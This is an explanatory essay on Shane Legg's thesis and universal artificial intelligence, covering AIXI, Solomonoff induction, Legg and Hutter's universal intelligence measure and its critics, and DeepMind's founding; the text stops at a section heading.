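# Universal intelligence ideas in the founding and mission of DeepMind

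## What is universal artificial intelligence, and who founded DeepMind?

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an artificial intelligence laboratory, in London in 2010. Their stated goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do. Google bought the company in 2014, and it now operates as Google DeepMind. In 2008, Legg had finished a doctoral thesis on universal artificial intelligence (universal AI), the mathematical theory of an ideal agent for any environment that a computer program could simulate. The best-known such agent is AIXI, which Legg's supervisor, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, defined in the late 1990s. No computer can run AIXI, but its definition is exact, and Legg treated it as a theoretical model of superintelligence, meaning a machine whose intelligence far exceeds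 that of any human.

### The founders and the company

Legg, a New Zealander, wrote his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), at IDSIA, a research institute near Lugano in Switzerland. It covers the theory of AIXI, proposes a measure of machine intelligence, and ends with a discussion of whether building such machines is a good idea.

Hassabis was a chess prodigy and designed computer games before he earned a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London. He led DeepMind from its founding until August 2026, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

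Suleyman came from social enterprise and public policy and had no background in AI research. He left Google in 2022 and, according to Gizmodo, is now chief executive of Microsoft AI.

The main dates are these:

- **2008:** Legg defends his thesis in Lugano on 17 June.
- **2009:** Legg and Hassabis meet at University College London.
- **2010:** Legg, Hassabis and Suleyman found DeepMind.
- **2014:** Google buys DeepMind.
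- **2023:** Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind.
- **2026:** Hassabis gives up the post of chief executive in August.

The last change left Google DeepMind without its own chief executive. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, took over daily operations as senior vice president and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Legg remains at the laboratory as Chief AGI Scientist, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. He is also managing editor of the new institute, a platform for essays on AGI that he directs with Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika.

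### Agents, environments and reward

Universal AI uses a simple model of the world, in which a system that acts, called an agent, interacts with an environment. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions bring more reward.

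Legg illustrates this with a coin game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses how many heads will come up: none, one or two. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar (or nothing) is the reward. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads more than two times in three, guessing two is better. A player who does not know whether the coins are fair has to find out by playing. A sensible player would count the heads and change the guess once the count clearly showed a bias.

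"As much reward as possible" is still ambiguous because it does not specify how to weigh reward now against reward later. Suppose one agent finds a way to earn 0.5 in every round. Another spends 90 rounds exploring, earning only 0.1 a round, and then earns 1 in every round after that. The totals are 50 and 19 after 100 rounds, but 500 and 919 after 1,000. The theory therefore discounts future rewards, multiplying each by a factor that shrinks with its distance in time. If each round's factor is a fixed fraction of the one before, the explorer comes out ahead only when that fraction is above about 0.991. Someone has to choose the discount before anyone can say which agent is best.

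### Predicting a sequence

An agent must predict an unknown environment to act well in it. Hutter took his account of prediction from Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician who developed it in the 1960s.

Most people expect the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 to continue with 9. But the formula 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) also produces those four numbers, and its next number is 33. The four numbers alone can't rule out this formula. Legg applies two old principles to this problem. Epicurus advised keeping every hypothesis that fits the data. William of Ockham held that an explanation should contain nothing unnecessary. In the modern form of his principle, Occam's razor, the simplest hypothesis that fits the data is the most likely.

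Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. Each hypothesis starts with a probability, called its prior. As data arrive, one multiplies the prior by the probability of those data under the hypothesis, then rescales so that the probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to one. Suppose a coin is either fair, double-headed or double-tailed, and each possibility has a prior of one third. After four heads in a row, the probability that it is double-headed is 16/17, and the probability of a fifth head is 33/34. These results depend on the choice of prior. Somebody who began by thinking that one coin in a million is double-headed would still be nearly sure, after the same four tosses, that the coin was fair. Plenty of data will usually remove such differences, but with little data the prior determines the answer, and Bayes' rule doesn't specify how to choose the prior.

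Solomonoff proposed to get it from simplicity, so he needed a way to measure simplicity. The theory uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a chosen machine. A program that prints 1 forever takes one short line of code. Legg estimates that a program that prints the digits of π is at least ten times as long, so π is the more complex sequence. It is still very simple compared with a long string of random digits, which usually can't be produced by a program much shorter than the string itself. On the *Marcus Hutter* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hutter explained the idea using compressed computer files that unpack themselves when opened. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the size of the smallest such file that anyone could ever make for the data.

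The definition relies on a reference machine, a universal computer chosen by convention. The choice has little effect on complexity, because any universal computer can imitate any other by running a translating program. Switching machines therefore changes the complexity by at most the length of that program.

A greater difficulty is that no procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that produces an object, we would have to run every shorter candidate. Some candidates run for an extremely long time before they produce the object, others run forever, and no general method can tell them apart. We can lower an upper estimate by finding shorter programs, but we can't know whether the search is over.

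The universal prior gives every computable hypothesis $\nu$ a starting probability of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. This is the chance of producing that program by flipping a fair coin for each bit. A hypothesis whose program is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the probability. The prior therefore favors simpler hypotheses, as Ockham's razor recommends, and it also follows Epicurus's principle of keeping every hypothesis that fits the data, because none starts at zero.

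Solomonoff induction is prediction by updating the universal prior on the data seen so far. Every hypothesis makes its forecast for the next symbol, and the prediction is the average of these forecasts, weighted by current probability. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that this works remarkably well. Let $\mu$ be the true process behind a sequence of zeros and ones, and let $S_t$ be the expected squared gap, at step $t$, between the predicted probability and the true one. If $\mu$ is computable, then

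$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} S_t \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu).$$

The total error over an infinite sequence is finite, and its upper bound is lower for simpler processes. For a process with a 1,000-bit program, the bound is about 347, however long the sequence runs. The proof uses the fact that the true process is among the hypotheses, with weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so the weighted average always assigns the data at least that fraction of the probability that the true process assigns. The predictor therefore cannot go on making large errors.

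### From prediction to action

Solomonoff induction is a method of prediction for an observer who doesn't affect what is being predicted, such as someone forecasting the motion of the planets. A chess player has to predict the opponent and also pick a move, which changes what happens next.

Consider first an agent that already has a full description of its environment, including the probability of every response to every action. Its best action is then a matter of calculation: go through all possible futures, weight each by its probability, and choose the action with the highest expected reward. Such an agent is optimal in its own environment and may be useless elsewhere. Hutter's step was to take this calculation and put the universal prior in place of the known environment, as Solomonoff had done for prediction. AIXI is the result. In each step $t$ it takes the action

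$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t}\, \lim_{m\to\infty} \sum_{x_t} \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{x_{t+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \big[\gamma_t r_t + \cdots + \gamma_m r_m\big]\; \xi(x_{t:m} \mid h,\, a_{t:m}).$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The history $h$ is everything the agent has done and received so far, and each $x$ is one response of the environment, made up of an observation and a reward $r$. The term $\xi$ is the probability of a particular run of responses, from step $t$ to step $m$, if the agent takes the actions $a_t$ to $a_m$. This probability is a Solomonoff-style average over all computable environments, whose prior weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ are updated on the history. The square bracket adds up the rewards along that run, weighted by the discounts $\gamma$. Each $\sum$ averages over the possible responses, and each $\max$ picks the best action at that point. They alternate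 because the agent sees each response before choosing its next action. The limit extends the plan indefinitely into the future, and $\arg\max$ selects the present action that begins the best such plan.

All the learning happens in $\xi$. Environments that predicted the history badly lose weight, so the plan comes to depend on those that predicted it well. The formula contains nothing specific to chess, coins or any other task.

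The same generality makes AIXI impossible to compute. The weights in $\xi$ depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate, so $\xi$ can only be approximated. Even if $\xi$ were known, the number of futures to examine would multiply with every step of the plan. In 2008 Legg wrote that attempts to scale the theory down had not yet produced a practical algorithm that mainstream researchers had adopted. He saw the theory mainly as a tool for studying very intelligent machines mathematically.

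### What Hutter proved, and how much it is worth

In general, no agent, including AIXI, can be guaranteed to soon do as well as one that knew its environment from the start. Legg retells Hutter's example of two unmarked doors, one leading to plentiful reward forever and the other to none, with no way back. An agent without inside information can only guess, and if it guesses wrong, it learns of its mistake too late to correct it.

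An agent is self-optimising in an environment if its expected future reward, suitably scaled, converges to that of an agent built with full knowledge of the environment. Hutter proved that if any agent is self-optimising throughout a class of environments, then so is the agent that uses AIXI's formula with an average over that class only. Legg mapped out which classes meet this condition. They include sequence prediction and a large family of problems in which the agent can always recover from its mistakes.

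This is the sense in which universal agents converge to optimal behaviour wherever a general agent can. The result is strong, but it has two gaps. First, it doesn't say how quickly the agent converges. If one button in a million gives a reward, about 20 bits are enough to specify it, yet an agent that has to search will press half a million buttons on average. By contrast, Solomonoff's bound on total prediction error for a sequence of 20-bit complexity is about 7. Second, the guarantee applies to the agent built for a given class of environments. Legg sometimes states it for AIXI itself, which averages over all computable environments. That full class contains both versions of the two-door world, one with the doors swapped, and no agent can be self-optimising in both.

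For the full class, Hutter showed instead that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. In the abstract of his thesis, Legg counted this among the strongest known results for a completely general agent. Both men knew it had limits. Hutter, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), called it a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal, and Legg pointed out that it leaves open whether all general agents typically perform poorly.

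Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every agent, even one that does nothing, is Pareto optimal over all computable environments. Suppose a rival seems to beat some agent. The two must act differently after some history. We can construct an environment that replays this history, then gives full reward forever to whoever acts as the agent does and nothing to anyone else. A short program can simulate this environment, so it belongs to the class, and the rival loses in it. Since this works for any agent, Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from any other agent.

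The same paper contains a result that seems more damaging, because it concerns what AIXI would do. Leike and Hutter showed that an unlucky choice of reference machine can give a large prior weight to a world in which any departure from some fixed routine brings zero reward forever. AIXI then sticks to the routine as long as it expects a little reward from it, so it never gathers the evidence that would show this belief to be wrong. When predicting bits, it could get only one in three right, while flipping a coin would get half. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem because it receives the same data whatever it predicts, whereas an acting agent sees only the consequences of what it tries.

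Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the reference machine, though they allowed that it may still serve as a gold standard for AI. One fix is to make the agent explore more than its own calculations recommend. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, a 2013 design that does this, approaches optimal reward on average over time in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. However, it must sometimes take actions that, by its own estimate, will very probably lose reward or be dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard of optimality by entering a trap that it cannot escape, because even a very low reward is then the best available.

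## How does Legg's thesis define and measure intelligence?

Legg's thesis defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It measures this ability by the reward an agent can expect over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Hutter had already constructed an ordering of agents with AIXI at the top. Legg worked in the opposite direction, from what people mean by intelligence to a formula. Legg and Hutter published most of the argument in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), six months before Legg defended the thesis.

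### Thirty-one definitions and one sentence

The paper quotes 31 definitions of intelligence, 18 of them mainly about people and 13 about machines. Legg and Hutter began with ten that they thought took a similar view. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, wrote about judgement and adapting to circumstances. The psychologist W. F. Dearborn wrote about the capacity to learn or to profit by experience. David Wechsler, whose tests are still widely used, wrote about acting purposefully and dealing effectively with the environment.

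These definitions describe an individual dealing with something outside itself. Success or profit implies a goal, though the definitions don't specify it. The emphasis on learning and adapting implies that the individual doesn't know in advance what it will meet. Legg and Hutter combined these points in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

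The definition names no particular mental ability. A statement signed by 52 experts had listed several, including reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and learning from experience. Legg and Hutter replied that intelligence is the effect of such abilities, and that a machine might produce the same effect with abilities that people lack.

Legg and Hutter rejected outright the definitions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Pei Wang that made limited resources part of intelligence. They argued that if a rat had human learning and problem-solving abilities, its smaller brain would not make it more intelligent than a human. They did want to count how quickly an agent learns from its observations, and their formula does so.

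Legg and Hutter picked the ten definitions for their similarity, so the agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. Legg and Hutter (2007) published a longer list, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, which became an appendix to the thesis.

### From the sentence to the formula

To formalise the sentence, Legg needed a way to tell an agent what its goal is. Explaining the goal in language would exclude dogs and most machines, and building it in would limit each agent to one task. He therefore used reward, much as an animal trainer does. The environment determines what earns reward, so a full description of the environment also specifies the goal.

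Legg defined the "wide range" as every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate. A broader range would include environments with no finite description, in which no computer could test anything. The environments can still involve chance, because a program can calculate the probabilities of a fair coin's tosses even though it can't predict them.

The universal intelligence measure is then

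$$\Upsilon(\pi) \;:=\; \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment and $E$ is the set of environments included in the measure. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight under the universal prior. The score $\Upsilon$ is the weighted sum of these expected rewards.

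Legg includes an environment in $E$ only if its total reward, over all time, can never exceed 1. Without a limit, the sum of rewards could be infinite. Discounting would also keep it finite, but would require choosing a discount rate. If each round counts for 0.95 of the one before, an agent effectively plans about 20 rounds ahead. Any fixed rate sets such a horizon, and some tasks need a longer one. Five moves are enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Legg wanted a single definition, so he left the timing of rewards to the environments, and $E$ contains some that give rewards early and others that give them late.

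Hibbard (2008) notes in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that the weights add up to at most 1. Every score therefore lies between 0 and 1.

The weights have to be unequal, because a finite total can't be spread evenly over infinitely many environments. Legg chose them by Occam's razor, which he regarded as part of intelligent behaviour. He illustrated this with a game in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Saying yes wins the note. After a dozen rounds any sensible player says yes every time, but the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg concluded that intelligence means taking the actions most likely to succeed given what one knows. A test should reward such actions on average, even if they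 sometimes lead to disaster.

Legg weights environments by their complexity, which is different from their difficulty. An intricate environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does is complex but very easy. He uses complexity because Occam's razor concerns which environment an agent is likely to be in, not how hard it is to do well there.

### A worked example

Suppose there were only three environments, A, B and C, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. A generalist gets a reward of 0.6 in each. A specialist gets the full reward of 1 in A and nothing in B or C.

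| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Generalist's reward | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.6 | 1 |
| B | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 10 bits | 0.00098 | 0.6 | 0 |
| **Weighted score** | | | **0.094** | **0.125** |

The specialist wins, although it fails in two environments out of three. The generalist would need almost 0.8 in every environment to draw level.

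With a different reference machine, A could take 10 bits and C could take 3. The generalist would still score 0.094, because it does equally well everywhere. The specialist would drop to 0.00098, about a hundredth of the generalist's score, so the ranking would reverse even though neither agent behaves differently.

Such a swap is consistent with the rule that changing machines alters complexity by at most the length of a translating program. Here the change is only 7 bits in each direction. That is a small difference in the description of a long object, but in this formula it multiplies or divides a weight by 128.

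### How the thesis ranks agents

Legg tested the formula against intuition by comparing simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores lowest, except for agents that try to do badly. It collects reward when any action would earn it, but can't exploit even the simplest pattern.

The next agent keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. It takes the action with the best record nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. This lets it use some of the structure in many environments, so it should outscore the random agent.

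This agent fails, however, in an environment that gives a reward only when the agent's action differs from its previous one. The best strategy is to alternate actions, but the table does not record the previous action. An agent whose table covers the last two rounds can learn to alternate.

That agent still looks only one reward ahead. Legg imagines a playground slide where resting at the bottom earns a small reward each round. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down in the next round earns much more. Over two rounds, climbing and then sliding earns about five times as much as resting. An agent that adds up its next two expected rewards will climb, while the others stay at the bottom unless a random action takes them up.

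The order runs from random action to a simple table, then more memory, then some planning, which matches intuition. Legg argues for it informally but does not prove it. A larger table takes longer to fill, so more memory could be a handicap in environments where one observation is enough and most of the reward comes early.

Legg's measure gives Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess computer, a lower score than a program that can only learn to predict endless zeros or endless ones. Deep Blue excels in one fairly complex environment but fails in almost all others, while the predictor scores higher because its sequences are so simple. Legg admitted that this result was counterintuitive, but said that it arises only with artificial specialists, since any person who plays chess can also continue a row of zeros. He added that, by this measure, AI research had gone backwards as it turned to ever narrower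 systems.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) treats the emphasis on simple environments as a flaw. It argues that an agent's score depends almost entirely on its results in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. The exact cut-off depends on the reference machine, but Hibbard had already pointed out that, on any machine, a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of the score.

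Legg did not know how high humans would score on his measure. He thought they might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses. AIXI, adapted to environments with bounded total reward, has the highest possible score by construction, provided that it and the measure use the same reference machine.

### Can the choice of reference machine be made harmless?

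Hibbard proved that the problem in the worked example has no natural limit. For any environment, some universal machine gives it a weight of one half and gives all other environments combined almost none.

The new machine runs the chosen environment when given the one-bit program "1", so that environment has a weight of one half. Every program for the old machine still works, but only with a long string of zeros in front of it. With 21 zeros, all other environments together have less than a millionth of the weight. An agent's score is then almost exactly half its reward in the chosen environment, so if that environment is chess, the measure of universal intelligence is in effect a chess test.

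Using a version of the measure with discounted rewards, Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that even AIXI's score depends on the choice of machine. If AIXI is defined on one machine, some second machine gives nearly all the weight to a world where AIXI's first action brings zero reward forever and any other first action brings full reward forever. Measured on that second machine, AIXI scores close to 0, while any agent that starts differently scores close to 1. They also showed that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the machine is chosen to suit it. They called the measure "entirely subjective", a striking concession from Hutter, who had helped to develop it.

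Legg had recognized part of the difficulty in his thesis, where he wrote that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the choice of machine. He expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple, and he reported that the ranking of his simple agents wasn't very sensitive to natural choices of machine. He also passed on a suggestion from the neuroscientist Peter Dayan to let agents keep their memory from one test environment to the next, so that intelligent ones could adapt to the machine's bias.

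The reply is reasonable for everyday comparisons, but it depends on someone saying which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried to settle this using the lengths of the programs that machines need to imitate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable solution. Another option is to require short translations to and from some standard machine, but Leike and Hutter objected that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. Their own bad machines may even pass such a test, because the translations can be fairly short when the routine those machines protect is simple.

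Legg and Hutter have since softened their position. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that both co-wrote, accepts that the choice of machine may matter in practice. It suggests gathering data from many interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on them. The data would then, in effect, supply the bias that the theory leaves open.

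### A score that nobody can compute

The formula contains Kolmogorov complexity, so no program can calculate an agent's exact score. Legg responded by distinguishing a definition from a test, and he compared intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check every possible regularity, so people run a batch of statistical tests. If they defined randomness as passing that batch, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed. Legg preferred to keep the strict definition and accept imperfect tests.

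Legg proposed to estimate the score by generating random programs, running an agent in the environments they describe and combining the results. In 2011 he and Joel Veness built such a test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Another option was to replace Kolmogorov complexity with a quantity that computers can calculate. Leonid Levin's version adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a short program that runs for a very long time no longer counts as simple.

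*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) calls the original measure practically uncomputable and substitutes a simpler one based on a finite list of weighted tasks. This gives a usable number, but someone has to choose the tasks and weights. A developer can also build a system specifically for the listed tasks, which is the problem in Legg's randomness example.

Hernández-Orallo (2026) gives a more ambitious answer in *Artificiality's First Exam*. In the 1990s he had created the C-test, in which people continue letter sequences whose difficulty is based on Levin's complexity. Legg and Hutter admired it as the only usable test they knew of that came from a formal definition, but they complained that it tested passive prediction and left out action.

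The new version uses a language model as the reference machine. A program is now an ordinary phrase, and the lower the probability the model assigns to it, the longer it is in bits. Computation time adds to the total. For example, the phrase "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" generates a sequence that begins with Italy, Slovenia and Croatia. This is a short program for a language model, but a bare computer would need a long one because it has no built-in information about geography.

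Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve language models. The more bits an item had, the less often the models solved it, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The models' scores also had a correlation of 0.76 with an independent index of AI capability. So a complexity measure of this kind can predict difficulty in practice. But the test still consists of sequences, with no environment to act in. It also makes human culture the standard of simplicity, whereas Legg wanted a measure that was not centred on humans.

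Genewein and colleagues still use the original measure to formally ground the terms AGI and superintelligence, but they say this use is "not literal". That seems about right, since the measure defines what a word means and can't be measured on any real machine.

### Are simple environments really more likely?

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome judging decisions by their outcomes across many environments, but they reject giving simpler environments more weight. They argue that "simplicity" is vague, and they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Scientists find both simplicity and complexity, as when elementary particles form galaxies and cells form mammals. Dominitz and Manski cite a recent defence of Occam's razor by Sterkenburg, which justifies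 simplicity by its benefits for learning without assuming that the truth is simple.

The charge of vagueness applies to the choice of reference machine but not to the formula itself, because Kolmogorov complexity is exact once the machine is chosen. Dominitz and Manski also criticise using Occam's razor to pick one hypothesis and drop the others, but Legg gives every environment in his sum some weight. Their main point still stands. Legg says that people generally regard the razor as rational and that intelligence tests reward its use, but neither fact shows that the world is probably simple.

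Legg's measure does need to weight environments unequally in some way. The researcher Bruce Edmonds had argued that a universal measure was impossible because of the "no free lunch" theorem, under which all search methods do equally well when averaged evenly over all problems. Legg and Hutter replied that they don't average evenly. Hibbard considered finite environments that never return to an earlier state, and gave equal weight to all those of the same size. He showed that every agent then gets the same score, because the past carries no information about the future.

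This supports weights that make learning possible, but not the particular weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$. Hibbard compared the environments in the measure to exam questions, and noted that one might well want harder questions to count for more. The weights can't keep rising with difficulty forever, because infinitely many environments share a finite total. He suggested writing environments in an ordinary programming language, with numerical variables and limits on program length, so that they would resemble the physical world more closely.

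Dominitz and Manski would start from decision theory instead. A decision maker lists the possible states of the world and discards any action that another action beats in some states and at least equals in all the rest. They say there are several reasonable ways to choose among the remaining actions, and none is best. The first step does not help Legg rank agents, because Leike and Hutter proved that it rules out no agent when all computable environments count. Anyone who wants to rank agents over that whole class therefore has to add and defend weights or some other criterion.

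### Is intelligence the same as getting reward?

The formula counts only what an agent achieves. Legg considered two people who are clearly intelligent but achieve little, someone who sits thinking in a dark room and the physicist Stephen Hawking without his wheelchair and speech computer. He answered that calling people intelligent means they would show it in some reasonable test. That test might be oral for a blind person or include a bribe for a bored child. Legg saw no point in calling an ability intelligence if no test could reveal it.

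Leike and Hutter describe a harder case, AIXI's "twin sister", which plans as AIXI does but tries to get as little reward as possible. It gets the lowest possible score. Getting the lowest score takes as much skill as getting the highest, because swapping high and low rewards turns one problem into the other. The measure therefore depends on both an agent's ability and whether it seeks reward. It could be made to fit Legg's answer about bribes only by testing the twin with the rewards reversed, which the formula does not provide for.

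Some later definitions try to separate the two. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) measures the computational capacity that lets a system achieve goals, without specifying which goals. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) treats Legg and Hutter's measure as one facet of a broader ability to generate new examples of a concept.

Another objection was that a truly intelligent agent would choose its own goals. Legg doubted that people do so at the deepest level. A person may decide to become a scientist or a rock star, but that choice may come from an inherited drive for status. Legg acknowledged that such explanations are controversial. For machines, he thought it was probably good that people would set the main objective.

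### Legg and Hutter's answers to other critics

Legg and Hutter had presented the measure at several conferences and collected the reactions. The most common was that it was obviously wrong. One of the two researchers chased a critic out of the building and down the street to ask why, but didn't get an explanation. The second most common reaction was that everybody already knew it, since the formula was only reinforcement learning with Occam's razor added. Legg and Hutter agreed that the measure follows quite easily for anyone who accepts that framework. They said their contribution was to combine the parts and to argue that the result deserves to be called intelligence.

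Some critics objected that the universe may not be computable. Legg and Hutter answered that no known physical law is incomputable in the relevant sense. Quantum computers may be faster than ordinary ones, but an ordinary computer could compute anything they can, given enough time. If physicists did find an incomputable process, a computable approximation would still be accurate in a very wide range of situations.

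Others said that intelligence is a human concept. Legg compared them with the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who had been sceptical about flying machines and, once aeroplanes were in the air, denied that they were flying. Everyone else widened the meaning of "flying", and Legg expected the same to happen with "intelligence".

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in an enormous table. John Searle's "Chinese room" argument similarly describes a system that gives the right answers without understanding them. Legg and Hutter said that they did not care how an agent works inside. If understanding, creativity or consciousness improves performance in some environment, the score already reflects it, and if it makes no difference anywhere, it is irrelevant to their purpose. They accepted that Block's machine would therefore count as intelligent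 if it performed well. Leike and Hutter later showed that a table that copies AIXI's actions for long enough, and then repeats a single action forever, can score as close to AIXI as one likes.

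## How did the thesis think an intelligent machine could be built?

Legg proves in one chapter of his thesis that no computable method can match the ideal theory, and he did not expect anyone to build an intelligent machine simply by programming AIXI. In the next chapter he tries to scale AIXI down, but he ends with a modest learning rule that hardly resembles it. In his closing discussion he names two other routes, copying the brain and artificial evolution. DeepMind could therefore have been following the thesis even if it never ran anything like AIXI's formula.

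### No program can learn everything

In Chapter 5, Legg asks whether a computable method could approach the power and generality of Solomonoff induction. He defines a predictor as a program that reads the first $n$ bits of a sequence and guesses the next one. The predictor has unlimited time, memory and data, and it counts as learning a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however late that happens.

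Even so, every predictor fails completely on some sequence. By Lemma 5.2.4, for every predictor $p$ there is a computable sequence $\omega = x_1x_2x_3\ldots$ such that

$$p(x_{1:n}) \neq x_{n+1}\ \text{ for every } n, \qquad\text{and}\qquad K(\omega) < K(p) + c.$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ is the first $n$ bits, $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity, and $c$ is a constant that does not depend on the predictor.

The proof is a diagonal argument. It builds an infinite sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier bits. For example, if the predictor first guesses 0 and afterwards always guesses that the last bit will repeat, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The predictor gets every bit of this extremely simple pattern wrong. A program for the sequence consists of the predictor and a few instructions that flip its output, so the sequence can't be much more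 complex than the predictor.

Guessing with probabilities doesn't help, because one can always choose the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. Leshem (2026) proved in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* that any such predictor has an expected error rate of at least a third on some sequence that another computable predictor gets entirely right. The basic argument is much older than the thesis. Sterkenburg (2026) traces it in *Solomonoff Induction* to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction.

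Solomonoff induction escapes the argument only because no program can compute its guesses and output the opposite. As Sterkenburg points out, an approximation that uses a computable rule to decide when it is good enough to stop is an ordinary computable predictor, and so is no longer universal.

A more modest aim is to predict every *simple* sequence. Let $C_n$ be the set of computable sequences with complexity at most $n$, and let $P_n$ be the set of predictors that learn all of them. Legg showed that $P_n$ always contains a predictor only slightly longer than $n$ bits. This predictor stores $h$, the number of programs of up to $n$ bits that produce infinite sequences. After seeing $k$ bits, it runs all programs of up to $n$ bits side by side until $h$ of them have produced $k+1$ bits, then predicts the next bit using one whose output matches the data. Once $k$ is large enough, only the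 programs with infinite output produce $k+1$ bits, and the data have ruled out those that produce a different sequence.

Theorem 5.3.3 shows that no predictor can do the same job with a much shorter program:

$$p \in P_n \;\Rightarrow\; K(p) > n - c \qquad \text{for every } n.$$

This follows from the diagonal argument. Any predictor in $P_n$ fails on some sequence that is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. The predictor learns every sequence in $C_n$, so the sequence it fails on must have complexity above $n$. The predictor's own complexity must then be about $n$ or more.

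The restriction applies only to a predictor that must learn every sequence up to a given complexity. A short program can still learn some very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence of a million random bits followed by endless zeros, and another can learn any sequence that eventually repeats a block, however random the block is. Even when the restriction applies, 1,000 bits is only 125 bytes, which any computer can store.

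The theorem rules out a short, elegant and very general program, which one might hope to get from Solomonoff's formula. The extra information has to be in the program from the start, because the predictor can't learn it by watching the sequence. A simple learning rule that comes with a large body of earlier training data therefore doesn't count as a simple predictor.

### Predictors that work but that nobody can prove to work

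Theorem 5.6.1 applies to any consistent formal system $F$ (a set of axioms with rules of proof) that can express statements of the form "$p \in P_n$". For each such system, there is a number $m$ such that, for every $n > m$ and every predictor $p$ in $P_n$, the true statement "$p \in P_n$" has no proof in $F$. Legg estimated that $m$ would be around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine.

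The proof resembles Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A program could go through all possible proofs in $F$ until it finds one showing that some predictor belongs to $P_n$, and then print that predictor. The program needs a description of $F$, which has a fixed length, and the number $n$, which takes only a few dozen bits to write down even when $n$ is a million. The program would therefore be a short description of the predictor it found. But Theorem 5.3.3 rules out short descriptions of such predictors, so for large enough $n$ the search can never succeed.

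In Legg's construction, for example, someone could write the program with the correct value of $h$ for a large $n$, but could not prove that the value was correct.

Legg concluded that mathematics can't discover very powerful prediction algorithms. He extended this to reinforcement learning, because an agent has to predict which actions will bring reward. The theorem only rules out proving that a given program has this power, so somebody could still build one and see it succeed in repeated tests. Legg drew a similar practical lesson in the paper behind the chapter, *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), writing that at some point the development of very general predictors must become "mainly an experimental endeavour". In *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (2008), Legg, Poland and Zeugmann saw "no hope" for an implementable algorithm that could learn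 any computable data.

### A way out through limits on computing time

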